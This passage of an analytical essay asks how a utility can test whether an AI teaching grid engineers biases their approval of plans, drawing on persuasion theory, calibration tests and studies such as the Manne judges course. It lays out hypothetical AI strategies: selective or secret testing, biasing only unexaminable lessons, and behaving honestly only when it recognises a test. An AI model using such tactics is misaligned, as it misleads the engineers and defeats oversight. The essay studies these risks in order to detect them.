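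The best predictions in this case are accurate below the approval standard and exaggerate only the chances of plans they raise to it. If many stated probabilities fall exactly at the standard, the predictions deserve a closer look, though a neutral teacher with limited knowledge could produce the same pattern. Tang and colleagues give an extreme example of how much a small error near the standard can matter. If every plan has a 50% chance of success, predictions of 49% and 51% are equally inaccurate, but engineers would reject every plan at 49% and approve every plan at 51%.

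Tightening the limit does not always help the learner. Feng and Tang construct a case with three kinds of event and four possible actions in which the learner does best when the limit is 0.05, because the extra freedom gives the teacher a reason to reveal the most valuable events. But when the engineers simply approve or reject each of the 100 plans, every increase in the limit up to 0.2 lowers their accuracy.

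### Does the teacher have to commit to a rule?

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the teacher fixes its rule for revealing information in advance, that the learner knows the rule, and that the teacher cannot distort the result. They think this is realistic where the law requires disclosure or where researchers must register a trial before starting it. An AI that adapts its course to each engineer has made no such commitment. Their result still sets an upper limit, because no other way of communicating with a rational learner who understands the situation would gain the teacher more than the best committed rule.

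A calibration test can replace a commitment. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2024) studies a forecaster whose listener knows nothing about the forecaster's methods and only compares past forecasts with what happened. In the paper's example, each day has an 80% chance of the same weather as the day before. A truthful forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A vaguer forecaster says only 60% or 40%, using each forecast for a mix of both kinds of days, so that it rains on 60% and 40% of them respectively. Both pass the test, but a forecaster who says only 100% or 0% fails.

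Over a long series, an informed forecaster can do as well as a sender who had committed to the best rule for what to report, provided the process is stable and the penalty for failing the calibration test is large enough. So if the utility announced that it would trust any AI with a well-calibrated record, that policy could give the grid AI the credibility to persuade the engineers with coarse information. Even a forecaster who knows nothing about the process can produce calibrated forecasts, so passing the test is weak evidence of expertise. Learning from experience may not protect the engineers either, because Jain and Perchet's forecaster can guarantee at least as good a result, and sometimes a better one, against a common kind of learner who drops actions that have done much worse than others.

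An AI might also run tests that nobody hears about. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who runs one public experiment and then further private ones, whose results it can hide. Drug companies are the motivating example, since they must register some trials but can run others later and delay or conceal bad results. A rational listener who suspects this treats silence as a bad sign, which can reduce the sender's gain.

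Suspicion of secret tests can keep the sender from getting its full gain only if the sender would want to reveal more after its best public experiment. Suppose engineers who are between one-third and two-thirds sure of a plan can allow a limited trial, but the AI prefers full approval. Once they allow a trial, the AI would like to test the plan again in secret and report only good results. If the engineers are uncertain enough about how many tests it can run, their suspicion keeps it from getting its full gain. But if they can only approve or reject plans, the AI can gain nothing more from the 60 approved plans and cannot get the other 40 approved. By Dai and colleagues' condition, it can then still get all 60 approvals from engineers who suspect secret tests.

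### Learners who take the evidence at face value

Dai and colleagues use the term "naive belief" for what a listener would believe if nothing were hidden. A learner who actually holds this belief is much easier to exploit, but she also leaves more evidence for a calibration test.

Suppose the AI uses a simulation that every good plan passes and three in seven bad plans pass, which produces the same two groups as the coarse concept. Now let it run the simulation twice per plan, with fresh random weather each time, and report only one result, a pass if it has one. The chance that a bad plan passes at least once is:

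1 − (4/7)² ≈ 67%

The 30 good plans and about 47 bad ones now come with a pass. Naive engineers still think that a pass means a 50% chance of success, so they approve all 77, of which only 39% are good. Their accuracy falls to 53%, and their average stated probability is about nine points too high. Engineers who knew about the second run but saw only one result would give these plans a 39% chance of success and reject them all. A calibration test therefore catches the AI when it misleads engineers about how it chose its evidence, but not when they understand how it chose the evidence and still get too little information from it.

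*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) shows that selection can help even a learner who expects it. Suppose engineers with a d′ of 1 and a threshold of 0 judge each plan from one noisy simulation. They approve 69% of good plans and 31% of bad ones. If the AI runs two simulations per plan and shows only the better result, engineers who don't know this approve 90% of good plans and 52% of bad ones. Their accuracy stays at 69% when half the plans are good, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the change. Engineers who know about the selection can raise their threshold by 0.56, the average amount by which it raises a result. They then approve 72% of good plans and 27% of bad ones, slightly better than with one simulation, because the better of two noisy results varies less than a single result. This improvement depends on the shape of the noise, but it occurs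 when the noise follows a bell curve.

### Experiments with people

Laboratory games suggest that people follow the theory's general direction but not its exact predictions. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022) varied how far senders could commit to a rule and whether receivers could verify the messages. In theory, commitment makes unverifiable messages more informative, because without it senders can say anything, true or not. It should make verifiable messages less informative, because without it receivers treat silence as bad news and senders have to reveal more. People responded to commitment in the predicted directions, but some senders paid too little attention to it. They revealed too much when receivers could verify the messages and too little when they could not.

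In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had senders choose true evidence from a larger pool, and separated the effect of choosing favourable items from the effect of withholding evidence. The results matched the theory's main qualitative predictions, and the paper emphasises selection over concealment. For the utility, requiring the AI to show a fixed number of cases would therefore not be enough if the AI could still pick which ones.

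*Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* provides more direct evidence of naivety. In this experiment, senders could disclose either one or two attributes. When they could disclose two, they revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to become more suspicious of anything left out, but the receivers did not. If engineers respond in the same way, an AI that learns from their actual verdicts will find that it loses less by leaving information out than human senders assume.

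Human senders also select evidence imperfectly. Ispano's *Selective disclosure* describes an experiment in which people with an interest in the decision withheld some favourable evidence and disclosed some that was unfavourable. An AI trained on thousands of verdicts would probably make fewer such mistakes, so games between people may understate how much it could gain. To find out, the utility could adapt the design of *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023), in which decision-makers considered whether to approve a project on evidence from either a human or a robot persuader. With a programmed persuader, the utility could fix the rule for choosing evidence, tell only some engineers the rule, and measure how many more bad plans the others approve.

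## From test results to the real decision

Suppose the engineers pass every test. They separate good plans from bad ones, their confidence matches their accuracy, and they do as well as engineers with a neutral teacher. The AI then proposes to run the whole regional grid permanently on the load-sharing pattern it taught them. No past plan resembles this one and the simulator doesn't cover it, so nobody can establish in advance whether it is good. The test results are useful here only if the engineers judge this plan as reliably as they judged the test plans.

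A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. Engineers who can't tell good plans from bad in familiar cases have no good reason to trust their judgment in an unfamiliar one.

### How much a clean record proves

Even for plans just like those in the test, a perfect score leaves room for failure. Suppose a panel of taught engineers judges 60 disastrous plans, a random sample from a large pool, and rejects them all. If the panel's real failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

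(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. With 60 plans the limit is 5%, so the utility can say with 95% confidence that the panel would approve fewer than one in 20 such plans. If the panel approved one of the 60, the limit would rise to about 4.7/n, or 8%. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the panel would have to reject 3,000 disastrous plans without approving any.

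Here n counts plans, not verdicts, so having more engineers judge the same 60 plans doesn't lower the limit.

Drug researchers use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the trial looked for side effects. On the grid, mistakes in the answer key could hide failures. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule also applies within subgroups. If only ten of the 60 plans were for summer, finding no failures among them is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% for summer plans.

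### One biased subject in a hundred

The plan that matters may belong to a subject that the tests never covered. An AI that teaches engineers about many subjects, from voltage control to storm repairs, might teach honestly about nearly all of them. Suppose it biases its lessons on 1% of subjects and the utility tests 100 subjects at random. The chance that the sample includes none of the biased ones is:

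0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the AI is biased on 1% of subjects, the utility would have to test 299 subjects to have a 95% chance of including at least one biased subject. If each test has only a 50% chance of detecting bias when it is present, 100 tests will miss the problem 61% of the time. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, those 100 tests will also wrongly flag about five unbiased subjects. The utility would need to retest every flagged subject with new engineers before drawing any conclusion about the AI.

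These figures describe only the subjects in the pool. A subject can enter the pool only if someone can establish which plans are good, and nobody can do that for the regional plan. Results can differ even between well-understood subjects. In Google DeepMind's manipulation studies, for example, results varied between public policy, finance and health, and between countries.

### From a direct question to ordinary work

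People may also learn a lesson but not use it. When an evaluator asks an engineer to judge a plan, the request reminds her to apply what she learned. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a lesson still works without that reminder. The lesson was a video of about 90 seconds on emotional manipulation, such as using words like "horrifying" to get attention. In earlier experiments, the video had made people better at recognising the technique when researchers asked about it directly.

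The researchers placed the video in a mock social media feed. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through posts and could like or share any of them. Partway through, a randomly chosen group saw the video, while the others saw one about bananas, freezer burn or curling.

Two of the experiments used real posts, and the video had no detectable effect on how often people shared emotional ones. A third used invented posts containing five kinds of manipulation, and again the video did not reduce sharing of the emotional kind. Only in the fourth, where all the manipulative posts in the feed were emotional, did the video reduce the odds of sharing one, by about a fifth relative to a neutral post. This effect was 0.16 standard deviations, close to the 0.21 found in an earlier experiment that showed people posts one at a time. The scrolling format therefore probably did little to weaken the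 video's effect, and the other kinds of posts in the feed weakened it more.

The experiments with real posts are weaker evidence than the third experiment, because an emotional post isn't necessarily manipulative and people may have had good reason to share it. Wang and colleagues also didn't ask their participants to identify manipulative posts, so the contrast between recognising manipulation and acting on it depends on earlier studies of the same video.

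At the utility, a bad plan may arrive among dozens of routine ones, some of which have flaws unrelated to the course. The utility could test engineers under these conditions by adding plans it knows are bad to the ordinary queue, without saying which they are, and blocking them from being carried out. Engineers should know that this happens from time to time.

### When much more is at stake

Engineers may judge a plan for the whole region more strictly than a plan for two lines. If nothing but their threshold changes, the utility can predict their verdicts from their test results. Suppose half of such plans are good, and approving a bad one is 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one. The best threshold for the honestly taught engineers, whose d′ is 1.68, is then 1.78, and they would approve about 17% of good plans and 0.4% of bad ones.

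The 0.4% figure is much less certain than it looks, because it comes from the far end of an assumed bell curve, where a test of ordinary size has almost no data. If the evidence for bad plans had a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the same threshold would let through 4% of them, about nine times as many. Confirming the lower figure directly would take a test of about 700 bad plans in which none got through.

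Higher stakes can also change how the teacher behaves. If the AI stands to gain far more from the regional plan than from any weekly repair plan, it may do best by teaching honestly about repairs, because good results there will make the engineers trust it. The engineers therefore can't tell from an excellent record on small plans whether the teacher is honest or biases only its most valuable lesson.

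### Passing an exam on one random question

*True understanding comes from passing exams*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes rewarding an AI when the person it has taught answers an exam question correctly. Armstrong wants to reward the AI for giving people real understanding because he worries that a true answer can be incomprehensible or misleading. For example, an AI might truthfully report that a strategy will reduce cancer without mentioning that it will do so by killing everyone.

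If the list of questions were short, the AI could have the person memorise the answers, so Armstrong draws one question at random from an enormous set. Someone who memorised the answers to 1,000 of a million yes-or-no questions and guessed the rest would be right 50.05% of the time. To do much better, the person needs a general method for working out the answers, which Armstrong regards as a sort of understanding.

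Many of the questions would be too technical for people, so a second AI explains the chosen question in plain language. It can't give the answer away because it lacks the new evidence the first AI taught from and never interacts with the person. Each question is close to a coin toss given what the second AI knows. The set also includes the opposite of every question, so always answering "no" is right only half the time.

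Including opposite questions doesn't remove the bias that matters most on the grid, which is the belief that all the AI's plans are good. An engineer with this bias will answer yes to "Is this plan good?" and no to "Is this plan bad?", so she will get both right or both wrong. Choosing questions for which yes and no are about equally likely to be correct helps, but only if the second AI's estimates are sound. Where the utility has ground truth, it can make half of the plans bad.

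One commenter on the essay pointed out that most of what the AI has learned may not matter to people, so a learner could answer nearly every question correctly and still miss the few facts that matter. For example, the grid AI might teach everything about the load-sharing pattern except that it breaks down in a heatwave. If one question in 1,000 depends on that fact, the exam will almost never expose the omission, and the AI will lose almost no reward for it.

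Another commenter objected that the AI could give people a compressed list of answers without any understanding. The reply was that a human mind has to use the list, and understanding makes that easier. This answers the worry about rote learning well, but a teacher can also teach to the exam by giving people a general rule that is sound except in cases the exam rarely tests. Armstrong claims only that passing exams is a necessary part of understanding.

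The single question is also more useful for training the AI than for evaluators. Over many lessons, it rewards the AI for teaching well. But an engineer who guesses will pass half the time, so evaluators need many questions to learn what any one engineer understands.

### Lessons that nobody can check

Random sampling of subjects or questions assumes that the AI teaches the same way whether or not it is being tested. Researchers have found that leading language models can often tell a test from ordinary use, and that some behave differently when they do. Suppose the grid AI biases 30% of its real lessons, but recognises 99% of tests and teaches honestly in those. Then only 0.3% of test lessons are biased, and 100 random tests will miss the problem 74% of the time. If it recognises every test, more tests won't help, because every test lesson will be honest.

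Armstrong's essay offers a partial remedy, which is to hold the exam as a surprise, with a small probability after any lesson, so that the AI has to prepare people properly every time. If the utility waits until after the lesson to decide at random whether to hold the exam, the AI cannot tell while it teaches whether one will follow.

The frequency of exams still matters. Let ε be the chance of an exam and D the chance that an exam detects a biased lesson. Let G be what the AI gains from a biased lesson that nobody examines, and L what it loses if an exam exposes the bias. Ignoring any gain from biased lessons that pass an exam, bias pays on average when:

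(1 − ε)G > εDL

If the utility examines 5% of lessons and detects bias half the time, the penalty has to be at least 38 times the gain. But the AI may be able to tell which subjects nobody can examine. For those subjects, the chance of detection is zero, so no penalty is large enough. The regional plan is one such subject, since an examiner could ask about the load-sharing pattern in familiar cases but would have no answer key for the plan itself.

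### Economics lessons for federal judges

A course for American judges suggests what evaluators can learn without an answer key. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges taught serving judges economics in intensive courses of at least two weeks. Its founder, Henry Manne, belonged to the law-and-economics movement, which analyses legal rules by their costs, benefits and efficiency. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of its funding. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

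Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured how the course changed judges' decisions. They compared each judge before and after the course with colleagues on the same court who took it earlier or later. In simplified form, their model is:

decision = judge's usual level + level for that court and year + γZ + error

Z is 0 before a judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, so γ is the effect of the course. The first term removes lasting differences between judges, and the second removes anything that affected a whole court in a given year. Courts assign most cases at random, so the effect does not come from trained judges receiving different kinds of cases. For about the first decade, the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on when a place was free. The main comparison excludes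 judges who never attended, because their decisions already differed from those of the judges who did.

After the course, appeal judges became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 29). Trial judges became about six points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison (interval roughly 1 to 12). The increase was eight points for crimes unrelated to drugs and about five points for drug crimes, though the increase for drug crimes could be chance. Ash and colleagues connect this weaker result with instructors such as Milton Friedman, who favoured legalising drugs. Appeal judges also used more economic language in their opinions, but no more statistical language.

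The evidence that the course caused these changes is good but not conclusive. In most versions of the analysis, votes on the agencies were already shifting in the three years before attendance, so judges who were becoming more sceptical of regulation may have been more likely to enrol. The result for agency votes also holds only when each judge's year has equal weight, not when each case does. Ash and colleagues reported more lenient antitrust rulings too in an earlier abstract, but they omitted this claim from the abstract of the final 2026 article and described the antitrust results as mixed in the 2024 manuscript.

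The study also had no neutral course for comparison. The other judges took the same course at a different time, so γ measures the effect of the whole course, not the effect of its sponsors' interests. The same economics lessons might have changed rulings just as much if a neutral body had paid for the course.

The organisers' intentions are unclear. Manne wrote to 11 large corporations, stressing antitrust, and all of them soon gave $10,000. But the organisers did not choose which judges to admit, and they invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones. One regular instructor thought this balance was superficial because the liberals taught harmless topics such as supply and demand. A former director used to tell judges that, if they were doing their job right, few of their cases should come out differently. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later one of the Supreme Court's best-known liberals,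 praised the teaching warmly, but her praise is not evidence that the course was balanced.

None of this shows whether the rulings improved. Other judges did not cite trained judges' opinions more often after the course. In *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?*, Baye and Wright (2011) used appeals as a partial check on whether rulings were correct, reasoning that a party who pays to appeal probably believes the judge made a mistake. They examined 714 antitrust decisions from 1996 to 2006. Parties appealed 22.7% of the decisions by judges who had taken economics courses from Manne's centre, and 35.5% of the rest.

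Much of that gap comes from 73 decisions by administrative judges at the Federal Trade Commission. None of these judges had taken the courses, and parties appealed 92% of the decisions. Excluding those decisions, the appeal rate for untrained judges falls to about 28%. In their fullest analysis, Baye and Wright account for such differences and still find a reduction of about 11 points in economically simple cases, although the result falls short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They find no clear benefit in complex cases, where better understanding would presumably matter most.

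Appeals are also a poor measure of whether rulings were correct, because many of the judges who heard them had taken the same course. By the late 1990s, about half of federal appeal cases had at least one such judge on the panel. A losing party might expect that panel to agree with a trained trial judge and decide not to pay for an appeal. Fewer appeals could therefore reflect better rulings or just more agreement among former students. Wright also worked at George Mason University, which runs the courses.

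### Facts and values

Even a perfect record of each ruling's consequences would not settle whether the judges improved, because part of the disagreement is about values. Armen Alchian, one of the instructors, imagined a capsule that would clean all the air in Los Angeles. He said he would refuse to use it, because poor black residents of the Watts district would then pay $20 a month more in rent. Someone could investigate whether rents would rise, but whether clean air is worth the higher rent, and whether the residents should decide that for themselves, are questions of value.

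The course explained how legal rules affect people's behaviour, and it also promoted efficiency as a standard for judging those rules. A judge might send more people to prison because she now believes that prison deters crime, or because she gives less weight to the harm it does to prisoners. The sentencing data would look the same in both cases. Ash and colleagues say the final assessment probably depends on one's views about how efficient these legal interpretations are and how good earlier legal thinking was.

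On the grid, the approval standard, A / (A + R), separates the two kinds of dispute. An engineer's probability that a plan is good is a belief about facts, and outcomes can show that it was too high. A and R measure how much a bad approval and a wrongful rejection matter, which people can disagree about even when they agree on every fact.

A course can lead an engineer to approve more plans by changing either her estimate of the probability that a plan is good or the probability she requires for approval. Suppose she gives a plan a 60% chance of being good both before and after the course, but her threshold for approval falls from 75% to 55%. Her calibration is unchanged, but she now approves the plan. She used to treat approving a bad plan as three times as bad as rejecting a good one, and now treats it as only 1.2 times as bad. Evaluators can detect this change by comparing her stated probabilities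 with her verdicts, but they can't tell from test plans which standard is right. The utility and its regulator should therefore decide how to weigh the two errors before the course, after consulting the people who would live with the blackouts. An AI with a stake in approval should have no part in teaching the engineers how to weigh them.

### Results and the conclusions they permit

The conclusions in this table depend on having a reliable answer key, where one is needed, and enough plans and engineers that any difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

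| Result | Strongest conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Taught engineers approve more good plans and fewer bad ones than untaught engineers | The course improved their judgment of plans like those in the test | Whether the AI withheld a more useful concept |
| Approvals of good and bad plans both rise, with no gain in sensitivity | The course made engineers readier to approve | Whether they had been too strict before |
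| Engineers approve more bad plans with an approval teacher than with an equally capable neutral one | The stake in approval led to teaching that let more bad plans through | Whether the AI intended this, since an effect does not prove intent |
| The trial finds no significant difference between the teachers | An effect larger than the trial could reliably detect is unlikely | Smaller effects, and any bias that all the teachers share |
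| Engineers' confidence matches their accuracy | The course has not misled them about how often such plans succeed | Whether they received all the useful information |
| Stated probabilities stay the same but verdicts change | The engineers' standard for approval has moved | Whether the new standard is better |
| Engineers do well in direct tests but no better in ordinary work | They can apply the lesson when prompted | Whether reminders at work would help |
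| No failures in n random, independent cases | The failure rate in such cases is probably below 3/n | New subjects, higher stakes, and an AI that recognises tests |
| Verdicts change after the course, but nobody has ground truth | At most, the course influenced the verdicts | Whether the verdicts became better or worse |
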